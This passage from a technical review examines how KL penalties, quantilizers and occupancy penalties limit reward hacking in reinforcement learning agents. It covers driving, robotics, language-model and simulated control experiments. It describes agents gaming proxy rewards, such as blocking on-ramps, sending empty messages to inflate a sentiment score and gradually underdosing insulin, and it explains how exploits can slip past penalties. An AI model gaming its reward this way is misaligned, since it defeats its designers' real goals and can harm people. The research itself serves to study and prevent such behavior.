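| No penalty | Copies of the agent | 85.7 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| No penalty | Recorded people | 67.4 | 7.0 | 27.3 |
| With penalty | Copies of the agent | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| With penalty | Recorded people | 76.3 | 9.3 | 14.7 |

The penalty made little difference to how often a car reached its goal when driving among copies of itself, but it nearly halved collisions when the car drove among recorded human drivers. It also made cars leave the road more often, though still much less often than the imitation policy did. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that the agents copied some of that policy's bad actions, though the agents ignored many others.

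The recorded cars can't brake or swerve in response to the agent, so some collisions would not have happened with real drivers. A larger study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), therefore counted at-fault collisions separately. It also added a 1-point penalty for crashing or leaving the road, and trained each agent on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving.

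The agents in this study started from random weights, and the cloned policy served only as a reference for the forward-KL penalty. The agents had no pretrained skills to forget, so the penalty wasn't retaining skills the way it did in Minecraft and NetHack.

Without the penalty, 2.1 percent of test drives among recorded people ended in an at-fault collision. The rate fell to 1.4 percent with a reference cloned from 10 minutes of human driving and to 0.7 percent with 30 minutes, and 30 hours did no better. But the share of drives that left the road rose from 0.6 percent without the penalty to 1.4 percent with the 30-minute reference, so the share of fully successful drives was almost the same, at 96.7 and 96.8 percent.

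Crashes were also less severe with the penalty. 2.0 percent of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3 percent without it. This is separate evidence of the penalty's effect, because the reward subtracted the same amount for a scrape as for a serious crash. The score on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic rose from 0.680 to 0.725.

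According to Cornelisse and colleagues, a 2025 system by Chang and colleagues used the penalty for the same purpose, with a much larger reference model trained on 500,000 scenes. The system replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, so its humanlike behavior could have come from those recordings as well as from the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues controlled every road user in self-play to rule this out.

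### Whether unhumanlike driving is an exploit

There is a good case that cutting through narrow gaps is specification gaming, as Krakovna and colleagues define it. The designers wanted cars that could share a road with people, but they rewarded cars for arriving, so a car that cuts through gaps to arrive satisfies the reward without doing what they wanted. Cornelisse and colleagues blame "reward underspecification" for such behavior in self-play. They also point to GIGAFLOW, whose developers produced natural driving with nine tuned reward terms and randomized training conditions. If more reward terms can fix the behavior, the original reward was probably the problem.

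Hurrying is the clearest example, because the agent earns more reward for it even though nobody asked it to hurry. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which favors arriving early. Driving agents without the penalty finished in 38 steps on average, and those with it took 64. If each step reduced the value of a reward by 1 percent, arriving at step 38 would be worth 0.99³⁸, or about 0.68, and arriving at step 64 about 0.53. The faster agent would earn almost 30 percent more.

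The objection is that much unhumanlike behavior earns no extra reward. Cars that all keep left do as well as cars that all keep right, and agents training with copies of themselves may settle on either. A car that learned the wrong side has learned a workable convention that its new partners don't share, rather than a way to exploit a flaw for more reward.

The collision results partly support this view. The unpenalized agent from 2024 reached its goal 85.7 percent of the time among copies of itself, but only 67.4 percent among recorded people, so it was failing by its own reward, unlike the boat in CoastRunners. In the 2026 study, agents trained directly against recorded people had at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3 percent when driving among recorded people, lower than any agent trained by self-play, but they did worse among copies of themselves.

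Unfamiliar partners explain only part of the penalty's benefit. In 2024, unpenalized agents trained against recorded people collided with them in 19.5 percent of new scenes, and adding the penalty reduced this to 11.4 percent. The penalty might have compensated for terms missing from the reward, or it might have helped the agents generalize from only 200 training scenes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say they don't have the true reward function and that it isn't clear whether the penalty can compensate for the missing terms.

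It seems best to classify choosing an unfamiliar convention as a coordination failure, and hurrying as a mild exploit if the designer wants a normal pace, since the discounted reward favors hurrying. The penalty brought the agents much closer to that pace, reducing their average position error along the direction of travel, compared with the recorded driver, from 13.33 to 5.56 meters. This is some of the better evidence that a forward-KL penalty can restrain behavior that a reward encourages, but hurrying may bring only a modest gain, and an exploit with a larger gain would be harder to suppress.

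### Robotics: when the reference is too confident

In robotics, a KL penalty toward demonstrations helps guide exploration or makes up for inaccurate modeling of the environment, according to Jacob and colleagues' review of earlier work. The second purpose is close to exploit suppression. A robot that trains in a faulty simulator might learn a movement that works only because of the fault, and a penalty could keep it nearer to movements people have used on real equipment.

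How well the penalty works depends on how confident the reference policy is. Suppose it moves a robot's joint to 0.5 on average, but the best position is 0.6, so the trained policy should average 0.6. If both policies have a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL divergence between them is 0.5. If both have a standard deviation of 0.01, the divergence is 50, although the correction is the same.

This problem causes the unstable training described in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, and it matters whether the penalty is meant to retain skills or to suppress exploits. A small variance may mean that the demonstrators had good reason to be precise, or only that the cloned policy was trained on too few examples. In the second case, the penalty blocks useful corrections as strongly as it blocks exploits.

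Wołczyk and colleagues' robot arm needed a penalty to retain its skills, but Shenfeld and colleagues' OpenVLA largely kept its earlier abilities without one. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers who use such a model and care only about retention could consider dropping the penalty and letting the robot depart further from its demonstrations. The OpenVLA result does not show that they can do without the penalty as protection against exploits.

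### The agents compared

The last column lists what researchers measured apart from the reward the agent trained on, or the estimated value its search maximized.

| Agent | Stated reason | Form of penalty | Ablation or comparison | Separate measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (Vinyals and colleagues) | Exploration, varied strategies, robustness against people | KL loss toward imitation policy | Elo 1,020 without, 1,400 with | Little needed for winning; use of interface advantages not compared |
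| SCC (Wang and colleagues) | Staying close to human play | KL loss toward imitation policy | No run without it in the main experiments | Matches against people, complete agent only |
| Diplomacy search (Jacob and colleagues) | Strong, humanlike play | Reverse KL during search | Mild penalty improved score and move prediction | Game results and prediction of human moves |
| Diplodocus (Bakhtin and colleagues) | Cooperation with people | KL-regularized planning and self-play | Tournament between complete agents | Scores in games with people |
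| Driving, 2024 (Cornelisse and Vinitsky) | Compatibility with human drivers | Forward KL in the loss, visited states | Collisions among recorded people: 27.3% without, 14.7% with | Similarity to recorded driving |
| Driving, 2026 (Cornelisse and colleagues) | Compatibility with human drivers | Forward KL in the loss, visited states | At-fault collisions: 2.1% without, 0.7% with 30 minutes of data | Realism, pace and crash severity |
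| Robot arm (Wołczyk and colleagues) | Skill retention | Forward KL on stored states | 80% success with it; without it, similar to training from scratch | Completed subtasks |
| OpenVLA (Shenfeld and colleagues) | No penalty used | None | Compared with supervised fine-tuning | Earlier abilities, not exploits |

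## How a penalty can block exploits and when it cannot

Few of the projects described so far measured exploits, but the penalty's mathematics gives some idea of when it should stop them. Whether reverse KL deters an exploit depends on how rare the exploit is under the pretrained policy, how much extra reward it earns and how strong the penalty is.

### The price of a rare action

Take a single decision, with the penalty subtracted from the reward. Training looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximize

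$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)},$$

where ρ is the pretrained policy and the probabilities must sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for enforcing such a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

$$r(a) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

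Rearranging, ln π(a) equals ln ρ(a) + r(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials gives

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \rho(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

This is the formula used earlier to compare forward and reverse KL, with the scaling constant Z left out.

Suppose the pretrained policy would use an exploit one time in a million, and the exploit earns 2 more reward than anything else the agent could do. At β = 0.2, the exploit's odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which brings its probability to about 2 percent. At β = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the probability is 99.8 percent.

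The change is sudden because always using this exploit has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 2.76, which is more than the exploit's reward. At β = 0.1 it is 1.38, which leaves a net gain of 0.62. A penalty strength that seems to work may therefore be within a factor of two of one that fails almost completely. Doubling the exploit's reward has the same effect as halving β.

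The formula contains only the pretrained probability and the reward, so it treats a rare but legitimate strategy the same way as an exploit with the same probability and reward. If a brilliant move has a pretrained probability of one in a million and earns 2 more than the alternatives, the best policy at β = 0.2 also makes it only about 2 percent of the time. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, points out that when the pretrained model is equally likely to produce either of two outputs, the proxy reward alone determines which becomes more common. A proxy that ranks them wrongly therefore makes the worse one more common.

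*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. β then sets how much weight the evidence gets. It is hard to choose because the appropriate weight depends on how often the reward is wrong.

The result also holds for tasks with many steps. For these tasks, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) replaces an action's immediate reward with its long-run value minus later penalties.

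This analysis describes the best policy, which training may not find. If the pretrained policy would find an exploit in one episode in a million, the exploit would be expected to appear only once or twice in VPT's 1.4 million episodes, perhaps too rarely for the agent to learn it. An agent can therefore seem well behaved even when the penalty is too weak to stop it from using the exploit once it discovers it.

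### A cap on how much more likely an action can become

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as human demonstrations, by their proxy reward. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it imitates the best-scoring tenth of what the demonstrators did.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the demonstrators. If h(a) is the harm from an action that the proxy fails to count, and h is never negative, then

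$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrators}}[h].$$

With q = 0.01, an exploit that demonstrators use one time in a million can have a probability of at most one in 10,000, no matter how much reward it earns. Under a KL penalty, enough reward can make the same exploit almost certain.

Carey worked out when this guarantee is the best available. He splits true performance into the explicit reward, which the agent receives, and an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer left out. He assumes that the demonstrators do adequately on the implicit part, meaning that their average implicit reward is no lower than −k. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can get:

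| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has a ceiling but no floor | Quantilization |
| Has a floor but no ceiling | Plain optimization or pure imitation |
| Has neither | Pure imitation |

In the first case, with a ceiling of zero, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q.

The ceiling matters because large hidden benefits in the demonstrations can cancel out large hidden costs in the average. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful actions and loses 1,000 every time. The guarantee therefore suits tasks in which the proxy may overstate an action's value but can't understate it by much.

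Carey's result also helps show how far his objection to mixing imitation with reward, described earlier, applies to the KL penalty. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of imitation and reward tends to settle on a single action. When actions are continuous, the demonstrators' probability of taking exactly that action is zero, so the demonstrations put no limit on the harm that action could do. Reverse KL avoids this failure because it becomes infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action the reference policy would never take.

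But the penalty's limit can be extremely loose. If rewards range from 0 to 2, the best policy can multiply an action's probability by up to e^(2/β). As in the earlier example, this is about 22,000 at β = 0.2 and 485 million at β = 0.1, compared with 100 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

A quantilizer keeps this advantage only if it applies its limit to whole episodes. If it picked from the top half of actions at every step, a sequence of 20 actions could become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. Carey avoids this by treating an entire policy as one action.

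The chi-squared divergence, χ², averages the squared relative change in probability and lies between KL and the quantilizer's cap. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) place all three in one family, the Rényi divergences. KL has order 1, ln(1 + χ²) has order 2, and the logarithm of the largest factor by which any probability increases has infinite order. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so capping that factor also limits χ² and KL, but limiting KL doesn't limit the other two.

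The following table compares them for an event with a pretrained probability of one in a million:

| New probability | KL divergence | Square root of χ² | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 10 | 10,000-fold |
| 50% | 6.2 | 500 | 500,000-fold |
| 100% | 13.8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000-fold |

The KL penalty barely increases when the probability of a behavior rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. That rise may be acceptable if the result is an awkward sentence, but not if it is a serious accident.

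### A guarantee for correlated rewards

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) looked for a condition on the proxy that designers could plausibly meet and that would still provide some guarantee. They require the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that a base policy visits, which could be the pretrained policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of traffic control. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But an agent that controls a few of the cars can raise the average by blocking the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never get anywhere. They say reward hacking occurs, by definition, when a policy optimized for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They call a proxy hackable if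 a policy that is optimal for it does this.

This standard is more practical than Skalse and colleagues' definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues say only a rescaled version of the true reward can meet. It allows the proxy to be very wrong where the base policy never goes. But it doesn't count every exploit as reward hacking, because an agent could use a trick to inflate its score and still do slightly better than its mediocre demonstrators.

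The theorem compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches a state and takes a given action there. Let μ₀ be the occupancy measure of the base policy and μ that of the trained one, so that

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}.$$

Let G be the trained policy's improvement over the base policy in true reward and G̃ its improvement in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

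$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof puts both rewards on the same scale and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy, which leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the base policy, this part has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can't raise the average of this part by more than the square root in the formula. If the proxy improves by more than that, the rest must come from the true reward.

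For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain can account for at most 0.3 standard deviations of improvement. If the proxy improves by 0.4, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.125. If the proxy improves by only 0.2, the true reward could have fallen by up to 0.125.

The designer can therefore train the agent on its proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ², using a weaker penalty when the proxy correlates better with the true reward. If the proxy reward improves by more than the penalty, the true reward has risen too. Otherwise, the designer can fall back on the base policy.

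The theorem is more useful for preventing harm than for guaranteeing improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are tasks where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The bound also applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits.

The penalty is also hard to set in practice, because the right strength depends on the correlation between the proxy reward and a true reward that the designer usually can't compute. The occupancy measures are hard to calculate too, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how far apart they were. If this network underestimates the distance, an exploit could escape the penalty even though the theorem is correct.

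### Small changes over long episodes

A penalty on action probabilities, like the one in most of the projects described so far, has no such guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for all f-divergences, a broad class that includes KL and χ², no matter how the designer scales the penalty.

Their counterexample includes two states. The true reward is +1 in the first and −1 in the second, and the proxy reward is the reverse. An agent that moves from the first state to the second can never return. Suppose the base policy makes this move with a probability of 0.001 per step, and the trained policy with a probability of 0.002. The KL divergence in the first state is then only about 0.0004, but the trained policy spends a third less time there than the base policy does.

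If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5 and each step's reward counts 0.999 times as much as the previous step's, β would have to be about 2,600 for the penalty to outweigh the gain from this change. A longer horizon would require an even larger β. The penalty applies only until the agent leaves the good state, while the extra proxy reward continues for as long as it stays in the bad one. Similarly, in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually leads to dangerous glucose levels.

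The total divergence over an episode is therefore a better guide to what an agent can do than the average per step. Let p be the probability that an event happens at some point in an episode under the pretrained policy. Making the event certain requires a total KL divergence of at least −ln p, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is smallest when the agent behaves just as the pretrained policy does in those episodes where the event happens. If the event depends only on the agent's own choices, this minimum is exactly −ln p.

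An episode of the diamond pickaxe task has 12,000 steps. If an agent diverged from the pretrained policy by an average of 0.001 nats per step, its total divergence would be 12 nats. That is enough to guarantee an event that has a probability of e⁻¹², or about 6 in a million, under the pretrained policy. At 0.0001 nats per step, the total would be 1.2 nats, enough to guarantee only events that already happen in at least about 30 percent of episodes. This example illustrates what long episodes allow and doesn't describe VPT's own penalty, which was a forward KL term in the loss.

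For language models that write a single response, penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this holds whether an action is the whole response or a single token, because only one sequence of tokens can produce a given text. The only remaining choice is between KL and χ². They expected the two kinds of penalty to differ once developers trained models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

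### Rewards with extreme errors

Even a penalty on the total divergence may fail if the reward is occasionally enormously wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and examine how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if rewards under the pretrained policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the pretrained policy arbitrarily close to zero.

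The construction is simple. The agent behaves normally almost all the time and, about once in t episodes, produces something with a reward above t. This adds at least about 1 to its average reward. Suppose that the pretrained policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. The divergence then depends on t as follows:

| Reward threshold t | How often the agent exceeds it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
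| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 |

The larger the error, then, the less divergence is needed for the same average gain. If the pretrained chance were e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, the divergence would stay close to 1 however large t became. If the true utility is light-tailed while the error is heavy-tailed, these policies end up no more useful than the pretrained one.

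The objection is mathematically sound, but its practical importance depends on the reward. Heavy tails make such policies possible, though training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Minecraft comes close to having one, since the caps limit the reward from most items and an agent has only ten minutes to mine diamonds. But bounding a reward can distort it. If a trading agent's profits and losses were clipped, it would be penalized no more for a huge loss than for a loss at the limit.

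Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see whether real reward models have heavy tails. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and these scores looked approximately normal and therefore light-tailed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked light-tailed.

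They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it in 1 percent of responses would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A more powerful search could still find a worse exploit, since they couldn't check every possible sequence.

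Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the best policy's utility grow without limit if utility and error are independent and light-tailed and utility has no upper bound. Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples without it, the reward is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. Selecting for an extremely high score then mostly selects mediocre outputs whose errors raised their scores, and the average utility returns to its starting value. They suspect that a link between error and utility explains why overoptimization occurs even with light-tailed reward models.

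A different penalty can handle heavy tails. In the example above, χ² is about 1,000 when t is 1,000 and about 1 million when t is 1 million, so a more extreme error receives a larger penalty instead of a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues prove that Rényi penalties of order above 1 keep the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and token-level attacks on a reward model, higher-order penalties kept the proxy more closely in line with a separate gold reward than KL did.

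### Imitators that leave too much room

The results so far take the reference policy as given. In practice it is a model of the demonstrators, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent that stays close to this model may still behave unlike the demonstrators.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to clone their behavior gives it a probability of 1 percent because it has too little data to rule the action out. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the people. The agent can then make the action more common, starting from that 1 percent. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* found problems with clones that were too confident, whereas this clone is too permissive, so the penalty only weakly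 discourages an action that people never take.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behavior and gives simpler ones more weight. Any explanation that fits the data so far has a variation in which the demonstrators behave the same way until some new event occurs and maximize reward from then on. The two explanations make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before it can favor either.

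The imitator therefore keeps giving the variation some weight, which shrinks only with the length of the extra instructions needed to describe it. If those instructions take 20 bits, the variation gets about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the original explanation's weight. Switching to maximizing reward then adds about 14 nats to the agent's penalty once, no matter how long the agent continues afterward. More demonstrations help only by making new events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues show that this happens extremely slowly.

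No one can build this imitator, so the researchers looked for similar behavior in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. It played a student and also served as the reference policy for an agent playing the teacher. The agent's reward was a small sentiment model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the design of the agent's network limited its total KL divergence over the conversation to 10 or 20 nats. The researchers chose a fixed limit because they couldn't find a constant penalty per token that worked well. With a constant penalty, the agent either found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty or never began to learn.

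The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher. These tended to produce empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Agents with the larger limit also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. They diverged mostly early on, while establishing the pattern, and little while continuing it. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model to the 20-nat agents 88.7 percent of the time and to the 10-nat agents 84.7 percent of the time.

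In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. This supports the argument for counting total divergence.

The experiment gives good evidence that an agent can exploit a reward within a fairly tight KL limit. The evidence that Mixtral was too permissive is less direct. A limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that originally had a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that teachers in real conversations fall silent in this way even that often, but they didn't measure this. The experiment also doesn't test their claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple. Silence is simple, but it earned a high reward only because of how this sentiment model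 scored empty replies.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator rather than abandoning KL. They show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because it would raise the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed reward. Their imitator would consider every sufficiently plausible explanation of the demonstrators and give each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations assigns. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help.

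If the correct explanation is among those considered, an agent diverges from this imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrators. Limiting its divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the demonstrators. But nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator well, and an agent kept this close to human behavior might have to give up some superhuman strategies.

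### When the demonstrators exploit the reward

Even a perfect model of the demonstrators does little to block an exploit that they use themselves. Suppose they use it in 5 percent of episodes and it scores higher than anything else they do. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 then uses the exploit every time. Its guarantee still holds, but it allows 20 times the demonstrators' average harm, which is enough to permit exploiting in every episode. Under a reverse-KL penalty, the agent uses the exploit half the time if the exploit's advantage is about 3β, compared with 13.8β if its pretrained probability is one in a million.

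Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem partly accounts for exploits that are common under the base policy. Such exploits lower the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, and the theorem then requires a stronger penalty. But the designer has to notice the lower correlation, which requires examining the demonstrations by some measure other than the proxy. If the correlation falls to zero, the theorem offers no guarantee.

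A penalty meant to preserve skills could also preserve the exploit, because it discourages changes to bad behavior as well as good. If the designer later corrected the reward, the penalty would make the agent slower to give up the exploit.

Removing the exploit from the demonstrations would address the cause, since it changes the policy that the agent is held to. Other remedies, such as VPT's caps on items, act on the reward and don't depend on the demonstrators' behavior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes another, which averages the parameters of several reward models so that each model's peculiar errors count for less.

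## Control experiments with a known gap between proxy and true reward

To test when a penalty blocks an exploit, researchers need tasks where they can see the exploit happen. In a simulator, they can define both a proxy reward and a true reward, train an agent on the proxy, and score it on the true reward.

### Imitating the best human games

Carey altered the rewards of three standard tasks and used recordings of people playing them. He also trained an optimizer on each proxy reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

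| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did | Human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a charge for keeping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | 380 |

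All three optimizers earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward. Carey compared them with quantilizers, which cloned only the top 50, 25, 10 or 1 percent of the human games by proxy reward. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizers in every task.

The quantilizers did less well against a plain clone of all the human games than against the optimizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer that imitated the top 1 percent of games substantially outperformed the clone, but the less selective ones did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the clone. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the optimizers in all three tasks but of the clone only in Hopper.

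Hopper suited the method because players who leaned the robot forward more also tended to do better at the task, so choosing the games with the most lean meant choosing good games. This correlation broke down under optimization, which increased the lean until the robot fell.

In Mountain Car, the proxy reward rose as the quantilizers became more selective, but their true reward was somewhat lower than the plain clone's. Selection may have introduced a mild exploit. A player who lingered on the right-hand side would have collected more proxy reward than one who finished quickly, so ranking by the proxy could have favored slow games.

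Video Pinball was the only task in which the quantilizer had a theoretical guarantee, because the unstated part of the reward could never rise above zero. But cloning a smaller, higher-scoring share of the games did not reliably raise the agent's proxy reward. The top 1 percent of 380 games is about four games, which may be too few to learn from. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, while a trained one only approximates it from a sample of games.

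None of Carey's agents used a KL penalty. The quantilizers imitated selected demonstrations, and the optimizers pursued the proxy without any constraint. The experiments show that imitating people can avoid exploits that reinforcement learning finds, but not whether a penalty would keep a reinforcement learning agent close enough to those people's behavior to avoid them too.

### Penalties in four simulated tasks

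Laidlaw and colleagues did train agents with a KL penalty. Besides a language-model experiment, they used four simulated tasks, each with a proxy that leaves out something important:

- In traffic control, described earlier, the agent drives some of the cars, with average speed as the proxy and short commutes as the true reward.
- In pandemic control, it sets the level of lockdown restrictions. The proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
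- In glucose control, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

In the first three tasks, the agents started from a cloned base policy, as the VPT agents did, so they could have forgotten skills as well as exploited the reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues also plotted the proxy reward, and the unpenalized agents mostly visited situations where the proxy reward was high and the true reward was low. In the traffic task, the agent blocked the on-ramp, which is clearly an exploit.

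The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the coefficient that worked best for each penalty. Higher is better. The action KL penalty is reverse KL between action probabilities, and the occupancy penalties use either KL or χ².

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
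| Base policy alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy reward, best occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The action KL penalty removed the large losses in every task. Without a penalty, the traffic agent did about 25 times as badly as its base policy, and the glucose agent about eight times as badly. These results are direct evidence of exploit suppression, which the Minecraft ablation could not provide.

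In pandemic and glucose control, however, action KL brought no meaningful gain over the base policy. The pandemic score improved by 0.06, no more than the standard deviation between runs, and the glucose score got slightly worse. In both tasks, any coefficient strong enough to stop the exploit also kept the agent from improving.

The penalized agent did better in traffic control, where it closed about 70 percent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. This may be because the base policy very rarely stops indefinitely on a ramp, so the penalty strongly discourages doing so. In glucose control, by contrast, harm builds up from slightly smaller doses that each look almost normal.

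The best occupancy penalty closed about 84 percent of this gap in traffic and 86 percent in glucose control, but only 21 percent in pandemic control. In the tomato task it did better than training on the true reward, which evidently hadn't found the best policy.

Some of this advantage may come from how the penalties were applied. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the action penalty as a term that can be added to the loss. Their occupancy penalty instead changes the reward, so it also steers the agent away from places where it would later diverge. The experiment didn't test an action KL penalty in the reward, so it can't separate this effect from the benefit of comparing occupancy.

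Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that agents without a penalty would exploit the proxy. The results therefore show what a penalty does when agents can find an exploit, but they provide little evidence of how often agents find exploits in ordinary training.

### Choosing a coefficient without the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best coefficient. A designer who could measure the true reward would have little need for a proxy. The published scores therefore show what each penalty can achieve with good tuning, and a designer with only the proxy might do much worse.

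This selection doesn't explain why the occupancy penalties beat action KL. The χ² occupancy penalty gave the best score in three of the four tasks, although the researchers tried only seven coefficients for each χ² penalty and 13 or 14 for each KL penalty.

In the traffic experiment, the true reward depended heavily on the action KL coefficient. The best result for this penalty was −1.33 thousand, at a coefficient of 0.00025. At 0.0001, which is 2.5 times smaller, the true reward was about 44 thousand lower, at −45.72 thousand. The theory predicted a sudden change of this kind. At 0.01, which is 40 times larger than the best coefficient, the true reward was less than 1 thousand lower, at −2.11 thousand, and still slightly better than the base policy. In a case like this, a designer who is unsure should choose the stronger penalty.

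The glucose agent improved more gradually. Its true reward rose from −459.9 thousand at a coefficient of 0.0015 to −154.5 thousand at 0.006 and −84.1 thousand at 0.015. It did not outperform the base policy at any coefficient, which is consistent with an exploit made of many small changes in dose.

Median scores can also hide failures. In pandemic control, action KL with a coefficient of 0.006 had a median of −12.26, the same as the base policy. But the standard deviation across the five runs was 11.82, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Two of the five could have failed without changing the median. This matters to anyone who deploys an agent after a single training run.

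The occupancy results suggest a way to choose a coefficient without knowing the true reward. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, which a designer can measure. A χ² penalty on state-action occupancy (how often the policy takes each action in each state) gave the best traffic, glucose and tomato results at a coefficient of 0.2σ. In pandemic control, it scored −12.18 at that coefficient, about the same as the base policy.

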